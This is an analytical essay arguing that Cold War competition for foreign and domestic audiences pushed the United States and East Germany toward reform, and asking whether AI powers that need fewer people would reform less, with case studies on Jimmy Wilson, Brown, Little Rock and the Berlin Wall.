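# Cold War Reform, Contested Audiences and Rivalry between AI Powers

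## The argument and the Cold War background it rests on

The United States and the Soviet Union fought the Cold War from the late 1940s until the Soviet collapse in 1991. They avoided open war with each other, and much of the contest was for the support of people neither fully controlled, including the governments of newly independent countries, the publics of allied countries, workers and conscripts. Some historians argue that this competition gave the superpowers a reason to correct some of their own faults. Advanced AI could remove that reason. A power that ran its economy and armed forces largely on machines might need the support of far fewer people, and the question is whether it would then reform itself less than the superpowers did.

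A case from 1958 illustrates the Cold War pressure. An all-white jury in Alabama had convicted Jimmy Wilson, a Black handyman, of stealing $1.95 from a woman he had worked for, and the judge had sentenced him to death, the maximum penalty for robbery. The jurors had also heard the woman accuse Wilson of attempted rape, though the state prosecuted him only for the theft. The legal historian Mary Dudziak recounts what followed in *Cold War Civil Rights* (2025). Newspapers in Ghana and Ethiopia condemned the sentence, and the communist paper in Rome called it an unprecedented crime. American businessmen in West Africa called their embassy in Monrovia to say that an execution would damage American standing there. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles sent Alabama's governor, James Folsom, a telegram about the foreign interest in the case. Folsom, who was receiving about a thousand letters a day,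 granted clemency with unusual haste to end what he called the "international hullabaloo".

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, predicts that automated labour could become the source of a state's economic competitiveness and that AI could let it dominate its rivals militarily. Suppose that, some decades from now, a court in such a state passed a comparable sentence and the same editorials and letters arrived. They might embarrass the foreign minister, but factories would not slow down and the army would not run short of recruits. If the state could also get what it wanted from other countries without their goodwill, it is not obvious what it would lose by ignoring the letters.

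### The setting

Each superpower led a bloc of states and presented its own social system as a model for all other countries. The United States promoted elections and private ownership, while the Soviet Union promoted a planned economy under a communist party. Problems within either country therefore reflected on its whole system, and the rival's propagandists used them as evidence against it.

Outside the blocs, the European empires in Asia and Africa were breaking up. Many of the new states, including Ghana and India, declined to join either side. These *nonaligned* states could take aid, arms and advice from Washington or Moscow, so both superpowers courted them.

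Communism also had followers inside the American camp. Beckley (2025) says in *The Age of American Unilateralism* that communist parties won up to 40 percent of the vote in major Western democracies in the early 1950s. That looks high unless it includes the communists' socialist allies, since the Italian party, the largest in the West, never got much beyond a third. Even a third is a large share for a party tied to the rival system in an allied country. The Stimson Center's *A Free World That Works*, which draws on Beckley's essay, gives the American-built order two purposes, to rebuild allies after the war and to contain communism. In a country like Italy, those were nearly the same task.

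Finally, both superpowers and most of their European allies drafted young men. They were asking much of the population, including people whom the social system treated badly, to be ready to fight for that system.

### The argument in four steps

A *pole* is a state, or a state together with its leading AI companies, strong enough that others must align with it, align against it, or find a place between it and a rival. The definition includes companies because private firms build the most capable AI systems in the United States. An *audience* is any group outside a pole's leadership whose support the pole might want. The Wilson case had several, from Ghana's Trades Union Congress to a group of Canadian judges who sent Folsom a resolution. Roughly, an audience can force a change only if the pole needs it, the audience can turn to the rival, and its choice depends partly on how the pole behaves.

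With those terms, the *audience argument* runs as follows.

1. Rivalry pushed each superpower to correct some of its own faults.
2. The pressure ran through audiences whose support the superpower needed and might lose.
3. Advanced AI reduces a pole's need for such audiences.
4. So rivalry between AI powers would bring less self-correction than the Cold War did.

The argument concerns change inside the rival powers and does not imply a milder rivalry between them. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace similarly write, in a line quoted in Small Wars Journal (2026), that AI will transform "the rivals themselves" more than the contest between them. The argument also does not imply that reform would end entirely, since courts, voters and protest movements have produced much of it without pressure from a foreign enemy.

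In step 1, correcting a fault requires reform, meaning a lasting change in law, policy or institutions that reduces the fault. Folsom's clemency saved Wilson's life, but it was not reform in this sense because it left Alabama's robbery law unchanged. The Ghanaian newspaper *Ashanti Pioneer* had asked for the law's repeal.

### Where the steps come from

The argument's claims about the past come from historians. The best-known work on civil rights is Dudziak's book, first published in 2000. Dudziak argues that from 1946 to the mid-1960s presidents and secretaries of state worried that racial discrimination was hurting American prestige abroad, and that civil rights reform came to look crucial to foreign relations. She adds that foreign criticism was one motive among several, and that where the aim was to answer critics, reforms that made the country look good might be enough. Historians of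 the welfare state argue similarly that Western European governments conceded more to workers because communism offered an alternative. Nearly all of this work concerns the Western side. Step 1 mentions both superpowers, but the case that competition with the West produced reform in the Soviet Union seems much less developed.

The claim about AI comes from a different group of writers, most of them working since about 2021. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that states have served their people largely because they depended on them for labour, taxes and military service. They then describe how AI could weaken this dependence. If AI systems produce most of the output, the treasury would gain less from educated and productive citizens. Human soldiers and police can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government, and automated forces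 would weaken both checks. If AI systems draft and interpret the law, fewer officials would have discretion over how it is applied.

Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion through economics in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or revolting. They are concerned about *labour-replacing AI*, which can do most of the work people are now paid for better, faster or cheaper. A government living on taxes from such systems would resemble a *rentier state*, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil and so has little reason to invest in its population. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a position paper, repeats this reasoning and concludes that governments should tax AI use before they lose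 the incentive to do so.

Two essays from online forums add a military side to the argument. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* links the spread of democracy to gunpowder armies that needed large numbers of men, and suggests that mass-produced smart weapons may break that link. *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* lists autonomous weapons, surveillance and an economy less dependent on human labour as three ways rulers could gain power while needing fewer people to cooperate.

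All of this is reasoning from incentives and from the analogy with oil states. Kulveit and colleagues say that the influence people get from being needed is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen it absent. That is a fair reason for having no direct evidence, but the claim still depends on how good the analogy is.

These writers also focus on domestic audiences. The closest source on foreign audiences, which drove the outcome in the Wilson case, is older. In *Rogue Superpower*, Beckley (2020) called the era of liberal American hegemony "an artifact of the Cold War's immediate afterglow". He expected ageing populations and automation to leave Americans feeling less dependent on foreign partners than they had in generations, and thought the United States might become a "rogue superpower" as a result.

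No single work seems to state all four steps. Drago and Laine come close in one passage, where they write that a classical liberal can today credit the spread of freedom and plenty to "the incentives of capitalism and geopolitics", but that this will no longer hold after labour-replacing AI. The passage does not explain how geopolitics contributed or mention foreign audiences. Beckley discusses the Cold War and foreign partners, but his subject is how the United States treats other countries, not whether it corrects its own faults. The audience argument is therefore a reconstruction from several literatures, and nobody has had to defend it as a whole.

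### What the conclusion needs

Step 4 follows only if rivalry produced reform mainly through competition for audiences. It probably produced reform in other ways too. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress funded science and language teaching because its members feared falling behind, and this did not depend on winning over a foreign public. If much Cold War reform came about this way, a pole that needed fewer friends could still have reason to improve itself. AI might weaken this motive too, since a government that expects machines to do its research has less reason to train scientists, but that is a separate claim that needs its own support.

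Another difficulty for the argument is that elected leaders still have to win elections, however little the economy depends on voters. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the explicit influence people have through voting and consumer choice from the implicit influence they have because institutions cannot run without them. AI directly weakens the implicit kind, but the vote remains, at least formally. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the vote would also lose force, because politicians would rely on AI systems for advice on legislation, and a state that gets less from its citizens would lose less by rolling back their rights. How much of the argument applies to democracies depends heavily on whether this reply is right.

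In a stronger version of step 4, rivalry would actively discourage reform. Kulveit and colleagues list geopolitical competition among the reasons states will adopt AI, because a state that keeps relying on people for defence, production or regulation could lose ground to one that does not. Drago and Laine apply the same logic to redistribution, arguing that a state that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind a rival that put the money into more AI. On this view, the competition that once rewarded governments for treating people well would penalise them for the expense. This reasoning assumes that a well-treated population adds nothing to a state's strength, which is the point in dispute, so the milder version, in which the pressure to reform merely fades, is safer to test.

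### Why it matters if faults persist

Powerful states have always had faults, but the damage has been limited because states that neglected their faults eventually suffered for it. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the worst systems in history relied on people, which gave those people some influence and brought the systems down when they failed to meet basic needs. A few AI powers that dominated the world and did not depend on people in this way could leave a fault in place indefinitely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a dictator, who today needs supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, could cement his power with an automated army and police that follow every order. Drago and Laine worry that a society could become "permanently static" even without a dictator. "Permanently" may be too strong, and AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American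 Competition for the Soul of AI* judges that neither the United States nor China is likely to gain a lead large enough for hegemony. But two powers that could not overthrow each other, and did not need to win anyone over, might each keep their faults for a very long time. Even a few extra decades of something like segregation would be bad enough to justify the worry.

The United States and China were the leading AI powers in September 2025 and still are as of October 2026. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, published by Perry World House and RAND in September 2025, collects papers on the race between them. *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, from the Institute for Security Studies, describes them as approaching parity, with a narrow American lead in the most advanced generative models. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the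 Washington think tank CNAS, reported that the two countries' leaders had discussed AI in Beijing in May and had told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. It also cautioned that building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, would not by itself make either country dominant, because that country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence.

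## When an audience gives a state reason to reform

The foreign outcry over Jimmy Wilson worried the US government because countries such as Ghana could move closer to the Soviet Union, but it led to clemency rather than reform. Whether rivalry leads a government to reform or only to limit the embarrassment depends on the audience and on what else the government could do to keep that audience's support.

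### Exit and voice

People who are unhappy with a firm, a party or a country can leave, or they can stay and complain. In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1978) calls leaving *exit* and complaining *voice*, and traces the idea that exit restrains rulers to the eighteenth century. Montesquieu thought that bills of exchange had compelled princes to govern more wisely, because merchants could use them to move their wealth abroad unseen. The French statesman Turgot hoped that America would oblige European governments to be "just and enlightened" by offering the oppressed a refuge. His hope resembles the audience argument, with emigrants in place of nonaligned countries.

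*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder 2017) turns these terms into a simple game between a citizen and a government that has taken something worth 1 from her. She can leave, which gives her a payoff of E, or put up with the loss, which gives her 0. She can also complain, which lowers her payoff by c. The government then either returns what it took or ignores her, and if it ignores her, she chooses again between leaving and staying. Keeping her is worth L to the government.

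The solution works backwards from the citizen's final choice. If the government has ignored her, she will leave only if E is greater than 0. If the government knows she will stay regardless, it gets 1 + L by ignoring her and only L by giving in, so it ignores her. If it knows she will leave, it can keep either what it took or her loyalty, so it gives in only if L is greater than 1. The government therefore gives in only when it values the citizen's loyalty more than what it took and she has somewhere better to go.

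Hirschman himself thought that voice should matter most where leaving is difficult, whereas in this game a complaint from someone who cannot leave achieves nothing. Much of the disagreement is over the meaning of "exit", because Clark and colleagues count any withdrawal of loyalty, including voting against the government, moving money or working less. The audience argument needs a narrower definition, in which exit means leaving for the rival power or backing its system. An American voter who switches parties exits under the first definition but not the second.

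Clark and colleagues also warn against judging an audience's power by how much it complains. In a longer version of their game, the government first decides whether to take anything from its citizens, and it never does if it depends on them and they could leave. The most powerful audiences would then be the ones that rarely have to complain. For the Cold War, this means that the number of foreign protests on file does not show how much force foreign opinion had. But the audience argument becomes hard to refute if silence can count in its favour. Better evidence comes from what governments did when an audience's options changed.

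### Four conditions

The game includes the state's need for support and the citizen's option to leave, but it assumes that the citizen knows what she has lost and wants it back. A foreign public may not know about a state's fault, or may not care. An audience is therefore contested only if the pole needs its support and the audience could switch to the rival, can see the fault, and would let the fault affect its support.

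In nineteenth-century Europe, people could exit states that did not need them. Governments let people leave for America in enormous numbers because, as Hirschman explains, emigration eased population growth and never seemed to leave industry short of workers. The emigrants also included many actual or potential revolutionaries. Many of the same governments extended the vote during this period, and Hirschman tentatively suggests that losing so many malcontents made it safer to do so. If he is right, governments sometimes reform because a troublesome audience has left, which is nearly the reverse of the audience argument.

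After August 1961, the East German government still needed its workers, probably as much as before, but the Berlin Wall kept them from reaching the West. Most of them stayed quiet for decades, which Clark and colleagues attribute to the lack of an alternative rather than to contentment.

An audience may also not know that anything is wrong. In September 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals, and the Soviet government did not admit it until 1989. Moscow could hardly lose many friends in India or Italy over the accident while so few people knew about it. Visibility is usually a matter of degree. In *Guns and Butter?*, a study of welfare spending in the two blocs, Obinger and Schmitt (2011) expected the rivalry to have most effect in countries close to the other bloc, where people had more contact across the border. Many people in the East, for example,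 could watch Western television.

Finally, support can be firm for reasons unrelated to the fault. The South African government was strongly anti-communist and enforced apartheid itself, so it was not going to turn against Washington over segregation in Alabama. Hirschman describes a milder version among citizens, who may stay in a country because they enjoy its power and prestige, or because they know how to deal with its peculiarities and would have to start again elsewhere. A government with this kind of support can leave many faults uncorrected.

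An audience will not necessarily push a state in a good direction. Many white Southern voters in the 1950s supported politicians on condition that segregation continued. Hirschman points out that capital often flees countries that plan to tax the rich or spread income more evenly, so owners who can leave may block reform. He thought the largest capitalist countries were less exposed to this because capital there has nowhere better to go, and that this helped explain why Victorian England and the twentieth-century United States both defended capitalism and tried to remedy its worst evils. Some of the reform that the audience argument attributes to rivalry may therefore have been due to the country's size.

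### When reform pays

Even a fully contested audience gives a government a reason to do something, not necessarily to reform. Propaganda, aid, threats or a closed border might keep the audience more cheaply. The following rule is a simple device, invented for comparing these options, and not a finding from the literature. For each option, work out

V·g − C

where V is the value to those in power of having the audience's support, g is how much the option raises the chance of getting it, and C is what the option costs them. Reform pays if its sum is positive and larger than the sum for the best substitute.

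Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reform would raise the chance of support by 0.20 but bring the leaders a loss of 12, because it angers people they also rely on. Propaganda would raise the chance by only 0.08 but bring a loss of 2.

| Value of support (V) | Reform: 0.20V − 12 | Propaganda: 0.08V − 2 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −8 | −0.4 | Neither |
| 50 | −2 | 2 | Propaganda |
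| 70 | 2 | 3.6 | Propaganda |
| 100 | 8 | 6 | Reform |

Propaganda is worthwhile when V exceeds 25. Reform costs 10 more and adds 0.12 to the chance of support, so it is better than propaganda only when V exceeds 10 ÷ 0.12, or about 83. When V is between 60 and 83, reform would be worthwhile only if propaganda were unavailable. If AI lowered V, a pole's need for foreign friends, from 100 to 50, the pole's leaders would switch from reform to propaganda. At 20, they would do neither. This example illustrates step 3 of the audience argument.

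If V stays at 100 but reform's g falls from 0.20 to 0.05, reform is worth −7 and propaganda still 6, so the leaders stop reforming although they need the audience as much as ever. This could happen if the audience came to care more about loans or weapons than about segregation. If the propaganda is about segregation, its g would probably fall as well, and the leaders would turn to loans or weapons. A fall in reform therefore does not by itself show that the leaders need the audience less. Better propaganda could also stop reform, because if its g rose from 0.08 to 0.12 while reform's stayed at 0.20, the leaders would choose reform only if V were above 125.

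A government can reform and also advertise the reform, but the rule treats these as alternatives. It also adds up gains and losses as if they fell on one person. In the Wilson case, the State Department wanted goodwill abroad, while Alabama's politicians would have borne the losses from changing the law. Folsom, by contrast, could grant clemency alone. Nobody can measure V or g for a real government, so the rule is useful mainly for working out which quantity a historical claim is about.

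### Revolt, imitation and persuasion

Governments also reform for reasons that do not involve a contested audience. In the best-developed account, they fear that people who stay will revolt. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) asked why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to poorer people who would use it to tax them.

1. A rich minority governs, and a poor majority could overthrow it and take its wealth. A revolution destroys part of that wealth.
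2. In most years the destruction would be too great for a revolution to be worthwhile. Now and then, with probability q in any year, it becomes attractive, for example after a slump or a lost war.
3. In a dangerous year the rich can tax themselves and share the money. They will stop when the danger passes, and the poor know this.
4. If dangerous years are rare, the offer is worth too little to prevent a revolution. The rich then extend the vote, which gives control of taxes to a poor majority. The model assumes that they cannot take the vote back.

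Some invented numbers show why a promise alone was not credible. Suppose the transfer is worth 10 a year to the poor, and they value each year's money at nine-tenths of the previous year's. With the vote, they receive it every year, which is worth 100. Under a promise, they receive 10 now and 10 in each later year when the rich are frightened again. The promise is worth 19 if the rich are frightened in one later year out of ten, and 82 if they are frightened in eight out of ten. If a revolution would bring the poor 50, they would reject the promise in the first case and accept it in the second. The promise and the revolution are worth the same to them if the rich are frightened in about 44% of later years.

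So a stronger workers' movement can make an extension of the vote less likely, because a constant threat gives rulers a reason to keep their promise. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state under Bismarck and became a democracy only in 1919, while Britain and France extended the vote. German men over 25 could vote after 1870, but Acemoglu and Robinson discount that vote because landlords controlled it in the countryside and parliament had little power over the government. In its scientific case for awarding the two of them and Simon Johnson the economics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) described the same commitment problem more generally. Rulers' promises of better institutions often lack credibility because rulers would gain by breaking them.

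The British evidence for the model is fairly strong. Earl Grey told parliament in 1831 that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution", after years of riots. The 1867 act, which enlarged the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million, followed riots in Hyde Park in 1866. The threat could also come from revolutions in neighbouring countries. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands adopted democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany.

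von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of what automation might do to democracy, doubts that fear of revolt was the driving force. The review finds little correlation between heavily armed citizens and democracy, and puts more weight on rulers' need for soldiers, taxes and educated workers. But private gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat that Acemoglu and Robinson have in mind, which came from crowds, strikes and mutinous troops. The dispute matters because the two explanations give AI different roles. If rulers extended rights because they needed people's work and military service, then machines that replace workers and soldiers remove the reason. If they did so because they feared a revolution, then what counts is whether automated police and armies make revolutions hopeless.

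A government can fear revolt without having a foreign rival, although after 1917 the Soviet example made fear of revolt hard to separate from foreign rivalry. Like people who might revolt, foreign audiences have reason to doubt that a concession will last once nobody is courting them. The United States could not, for example, have reassured Ghana by giving it a vote in the Alabama legislature. Passing a law that is hard to repeal is probably the closest substitute for a vote.

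A government may also copy a rival simply because the rival's methods work, which partly explains American spending on science after Sputnik. Fear of an audience can also lead a government to copy others. In the early 1970s, as Obinger and Schmitt recount, Leonid Brezhnev urged Poland's leaders to learn from other socialist countries and modernise their social policies because months of Polish unrest had alarmed him.

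Persuasion is different again, because those in power come to think that the fault is wrong. Acemoglu and Robinson accept this explanation for British women's suffrage, because the suffragettes posed no serious threat of revolution and giving women the vote did not obviously move money from rich to poor. Acemoglu and Robinson reject it for the extension of the vote to poor men because of the timing. Rousseau and Paine had readers across Europe by the early nineteenth century, yet elites in Sweden and Germany extended the vote long after those in Britain and France. This argument is reasonable, though ideas can persuade people long after they first spread.

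These motives are hard to tell apart in a single decision, since a minister can be both ashamed of a law and worried about Ghana. But they would lead governments to act differently once the audience stopped mattering. A persuaded government would continue to reform, one copying a rival would continue as long as the rival did better, and one that reformed only to win the audience would stop.

### The Berlin Wall

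East Germany before 1961 met the four conditions about as clearly as any case could. The people leaving were mostly young and skilled, and the economy was short of labour. East Germans could leave for good through West Berlin, and they could compare their lives with those of West Germans. Many left because of particular policies, such as pressure on farmers to join collective farms.

The flight did produce concessions at first. In *On Measures to Improve the Health of the Political Situation* (1953), an order dated 2 June, the USSR Council of Ministers counted 447,000 people who had fled to West Germany since January 1951, including 8,000 members of the barracked police. More than 120,000 had left in the first four months of 1953. The Soviet leaders blamed the forced pace of socialism, for which they admitted sharing responsibility. They told East Germany's leaders to dissolve collective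 farms that people had joined unwillingly, make more consumer goods, review the cases of people jailed on thin evidence, and stop harassing the church. A week later, in *From a Communiqué by the Politburo of the Central Committee* (1953), the Politburo of East Germany's ruling party, the SED, acknowledged mistakes and promised better living standards.

Workers rose against the government on 17 June, after both documents, so the concessions were not a response to the uprising. Flight was probably not the only motive, though, because Soviet leaders already saw a threat to political stability and also wanted influence in West Germany. The party later resumed collectivising farms and finished in 1960, so the farmers who had distrusted its promise and left were right, and its retreat in 1953 was not reform in the sense of a lasting change.

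East German leaders also tried cheaper methods. A Soviet document in the Wilson Center Digital Archive lists the wage rises of June 1952 among measures adopted partly to stop people defecting. The SED Politburo's *Further Measures in the Fight against Republikflucht* ("flight from the republic"), issued in December 1953, concentrated on what the party saw as West German attempts to lure away skilled workers. By Obinger and Schmitt's figures, about 3.6 million people had left before the government built the Wall in August 1961. Hirschman wrote that the government had not bothered to look for ways of making itself more attractive, but the documents from 1952 and 1953 suggest that it had tried, briefly and without giving up much.

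Hirschman compares East Germany with Ireland. Irish emigration, mostly to Britain, reached about 15 per thousand inhabitants a year between 1956 and 1961, and the Irish worried that their country was dying. In 1958 their government adopted a national economic plan to develop the country and keep people there. Emigration fell in the 1960s, although Hirschman leaves open whether the plan or a weaker British economy was the cause. Both governments badly needed to keep people at home, but reform carried very different risks for those in power. Irish politicians faced elections in which emigration had become an issue. The SED risked losing power if it allowed real political freedom, and a liberal East Germany next to a larger and richer West Germany might have had no reason to exist.

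The Wall also shows that greater need does not always favour reform. If we add a wall with a g of 0.60 and a C of 40 to the invented numbers above, it beats both propaganda and reform once V passes about 73, and reform is not the best choice at any value of V. A government that badly needs people has a strong motive to please them and an equally strong one to lock them in. Foreign audiences such as India may be better placed, because neither superpower could wall them in.

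East Germany's welfare record after 1961 does not fit the idea that closing the exit removed the pressure on the state. Erich Honecker, who replaced Walter Ulbricht as leader in 1971, expanded social policy and consumption, and by 1989 subsidies for everyday goods made up about a quarter of public spending. Obinger and Schmitt give several motives that do not require an open border: humiliating comparisons with Western living standards, fear of unrest, Soviet pressure, and the control gained by handing out benefits. They also mention the need to prevent emigration, but in East Germany the Wall had mostly stopped it. Fear of revolt seems to explain this expansion better than competition for people who could leave.

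How much this damages the definition depends on which fault is meant. People had left because of poor living standards and the lack of political freedom. The welfare expansion did at least partly improve living standards, so on that fault the government kept improving things even though it no longer had to worry about people leaving. It conceded little on political freedom, and there the new benefits look more like a substitute for reform.

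In May 1989 Hungary began opening its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out again. Hirschman returned to the case in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) because mass flight and mass protest, which people had mostly experienced as alternatives, now reinforced each other. Clark and colleagues conclude that the government had depended on its citizens all along and had ignored them only because they could not leave. That is plausible, but by then the Soviet Union had also made it clear that its troops would not rescue the regime. The government opened the Wall on 9 November, and within a year East Germany ceased to exist.

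## Foreign opinion and civil rights in the United States

The United States could not control Indians or Nigerians, and for about twenty years after 1945 its diplomats had to explain to them why Black people in the American South often could not vote or eat in the same restaurants as white people. This is probably the best-documented case of a foreign audience pressing a great power to reform. *Desegregation as a Cold War Imperative* (Dudziak 1988) made the argument twelve years before Dudziak's book appeared. The political scientist Azza Salama Layton later traced the international pressure from 1941 to 1960, and the sociologist John Skrentny (1998), in *The effect of the Cold War on African-American civil rights*, wrote about a "world audience" for American race relations up to 1968.

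Simplified, the argument has four links:

1. Lynchings and segregation made news abroad, and Soviet journalists and broadcasters publicised them.
2. American embassies reported the coverage to Washington.
3. The State Department concluded that segregation was costing the country support, and told the rest of the government so.
4. The federal government changed policy or pushed for a change in the law.

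Plenty of evidence shows that news about civil rights in the United States spread abroad and that embassies reported this. It is harder to show that the reports led to federal action, because presidents and judges had other reasons to act.

### Reports from the embassies

In July 1946 a white mob near Monroe, Georgia, shot dead two Black couples. One of the four, George Dorsey, had recently come home after five years in the Army. In August the Soviet newspaper *Trud* cited the killings in an article on the position of Black Americans, and the American embassy in Moscow called it typical of frequent Soviet comment. By 1949, according to Dudziak, race in America was a principal theme of Soviet propaganda.

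Much of the foreign coverage of American racism was independent of Moscow. Newspapers in Ceylon printed Reuters reports. The *Fiji Times & Herald* described the Georgia murders and noted how few Black Georgians had dared to vote, although the Supreme Court had upheld their right to do so. Chester Bowles, who became ambassador to India in 1951, found that "the number one question" Asians had about the United States was how it treated Black people.

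The diplomats first sought to improve the coverage. The American consul in Fiji planned to raise the offending article tactfully with the editor. Embassy staff in Ceylon decided to write a short account of the country's own caste system. In a pamphlet it distributed later, *The Negro in American Life*, Washington acknowledged the history of slavery and presented the progress since then as proof that democracy could correct itself. These were easy substitutes for reform. In terms of the decision rule, their weakness was that each new lynching made them less likely to persuade anyone.

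Foreign audiences differed in how much pressure they could apply. India, as a nonaligned state, fitted the definition of a contested audience fairly well. Fiji was a British colony without a foreign policy of its own. The Philippines was a close ally, but American officials worried about opinion there too. When California's highest court struck down the state's ban on interracial marriage in 1948, the *Manila Chronicle* welcomed the ruling on behalf of Filipino labourers in the state, and the American chargé d'affaires thought it would help weaken "Asia for the Asiatics" feeling.

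In 1948 an editorial writer at the Shanghai newspaper *Ta Kung Pao* argued that if the United States merely wanted to dominate the world, the atomic bomb and the dollar would be enough, at least for a while. If it wanted to lead, it would also need "a kind of moral superiority". The American consul general thought this was close to the communist line. But foreign criticism did depend for its force on the American wish to lead, because a government content to dominate could have ignored it.

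The embassy reports show that American officials feared segregation would lose the United States support abroad, but not that any government changed sides because of it. India had many other reasons to stay neutral. The officials' fear is enough to explain what Washington did, but they may have overrated the danger.

### The government's brief in *Brown*

In the early 1950s the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the leading civil rights organisation, was suing several school districts that segregated pupils by race. In December 1952 the Justice Department filed a brief in support of the NAACP in the case that became *Brown v. Board of Education*. Dudziak (2004) points out in *Brown as a Cold War Case* that the only reason the department's lawyers gave for the government's involvement was that segregation harmed foreign relations. They wrote that discrimination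 provided "grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and made even friendly nations doubt America's commitment to democracy. They also quoted Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who called discrimination "a source of constant embarrassment" in day-to-day diplomacy.

The lawyers may have had other motives. Because the government was not a party to the case, they had to explain its interest. States were responsible for schools and the federal government for foreign policy, so a lawyer who opposed segregation on moral grounds might well have chosen the same argument. An electoral motive is less plausible, because Dwight Eisenhower had won the presidency a month earlier and Harry Truman's administration was about to leave office.

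It is also unclear how far the argument influenced the Supreme Court, which ruled in May 1954 that segregated public schools were unconstitutional. The opinion does not mention the Cold War, but Dudziak found evidence of the justices' concern in their letters, speeches and travel files. When Justice William O. Douglas visited India in 1950, the first question he was asked was why America tolerated lynching. Chief Justice Earl Warren told the American Bar Association in August 1954 that the American system was on trial "both at home and abroad". Warren spoke three months after the ruling, so his remark is weak evidence of what had persuaded him. Douglas's experience is better evidence, but it shows only that he knew about foreign opinion.

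The ruling impressed both nonaligned and allied audiences. Every daily newspaper in India put it on the front page. Clare Boothe Luce, the ambassador in Rome, thought it had undercut Italian communist propaganda on race. According to Tang's *The Cold War and Civil Rights*, the Voice of America, the government's foreign radio service, broadcast the news in 35 languages within an hour. Officials planned to show audiences in 90 countries a film of Black and white children going to school together in Baltimore.

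A writer in the Soviet newspaper *Izvestia* dismissed the *Brown* ruling as propaganda and pointed out that the Court had put off carrying it out. He was right about the delay. In 1955 the justices told school districts to desegregate "with all deliberate speed", without yet giving the children who had brought the cases the right to attend a desegregated school. *Brown* was still a reform because it permanently removed the legal basis for school segregation. But American broadcasters could advertise the whole reform on the day of the ruling, while most Southern schools stayed segregated for years.

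### Little Rock and Jimmy Wilson

In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas, Orval Faubus, tried to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock, and television crews filmed white mobs abusing them. Two months earlier Eisenhower had said he could not imagine sending troops to enforce a federal court's orders. Now he sent them, and told the country it would be hard to exaggerate the damage the crisis was doing to its prestige and even its safety. Tang thinks he acted both to uphold the law and to protect America's reputation. A governor's open defiance of a federal court would probably have led him to send troops anyway, but the foreign coverage made it harder to wait.

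Newspapers abroad praised Eisenhower for sending soldiers to Little Rock. Arkansas then passed a "pupil placement law", which let officials keep most schools segregated by deciding case by case whether a child could change schools. When the Supreme Court upheld such laws in Southern states, foreign newspapers that had followed Little Rock in detail did not report the decisions. Dudziak (1997), in *The Little Rock Crisis and Foreign Affairs*, takes the case as evidence that a reform which looked good could be enough to satisfy foreign opinion. *When Interests Diverge*, a review of her book, compares foreign attention to a panopticon, a prison whose inmates behave because a guard may be watching. The comparison also suggests that foreign pressure is limited to what observers abroad can see, and officials' placement decisions were harder to see than soldiers outside a school.

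Jimmy Wilson's death sentence in 1958 was much easier to see and understand. Protests came from nonaligned Ghana, but also from Canada, Norway, Britain and the Netherlands, all American allies. Governor Folsom of Alabama complained that he was "snowed under" with mail from Toronto. Much of the pressure therefore came from people whose countries had no real prospect of joining the Soviet bloc. This suggests that allied opinion could matter even when nobody expected an ally to leave, which the strict definition of a contested audience would miss. Folsom was also in the last months of his term and could not immediately run again, so granting clemency was less risky for him than for most Southern governors.

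### African diplomats on Route 40

In 1960, seventeen African countries became independent. Their diplomats often drove along Route 40 between the United Nations in New York and their embassies in Washington, and Dudziak describes how restaurants in Maryland turned them away. In 1961 one turned away Adam Malick Sow, the ambassador of Chad. Most of the new African states were nonaligned, and the US government wanted to win them over, along with those that remained close to a former colonial power, as Chad did to France.

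The government could have solved this diplomatic problem without doing anything for Black Americans. According to an aide, President Kennedy suggested that the ambassadors fly. Restaurants could also serve foreigners while still refusing Black Americans. Three Black reporters from a Baltimore newspaper tested this in 1961 by dressing as officials from an invented African country, and some restaurants that normally excluded Black customers served them.

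State Department officials also lobbied Maryland's legislators for a law that would protect everyone. The Congress of Racial Equality (CORE), a civil rights group that had also pressed Secretary Dulles to intervene in the Wilson case, threatened mass protests along the road, and in 1961 several dozen restaurants agreed to serve Black customers. Maryland passed a law against discrimination in restaurants and hotels in 1963, although it did not at first cover every county. Foreign pressure mattered in this small reform because the insulted customers represented governments, but CORE's threat explains the restaurant owners' decision better than diplomacy does.

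### Birmingham and Addis Ababa

Kennedy had hoped to delay civil rights legislation because he feared that it would interfere with his other bills and his foreign policy. In May 1963 firefighters in Birmingham, Alabama, turned high-pressure hoses on demonstrators, and the city's police commissioner, Eugene "Bull" Connor, used dogs against them. Later that month the leaders of about thirty independent African states met in Addis Ababa to found the Organization of African Unity. Uganda's prime minister, Milton Obote, sent Kennedy a public letter of protest about Birmingham. In a resolution, the leaders expressed concern about racial discrimination, particularly in the United States, warned that such discrimination could seriously damage relations, and thanked the federal government for its efforts against it.

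The states at Addis Ababa fit the definition of a contested audience more closely than any other audience in these episodes. Most were nonaligned, they had votes at the United Nations, and their leaders said openly that relations with the United States would depend partly on its racial discrimination. By thanking the federal government, they rewarded the part of the American state that was more likely to act against it.

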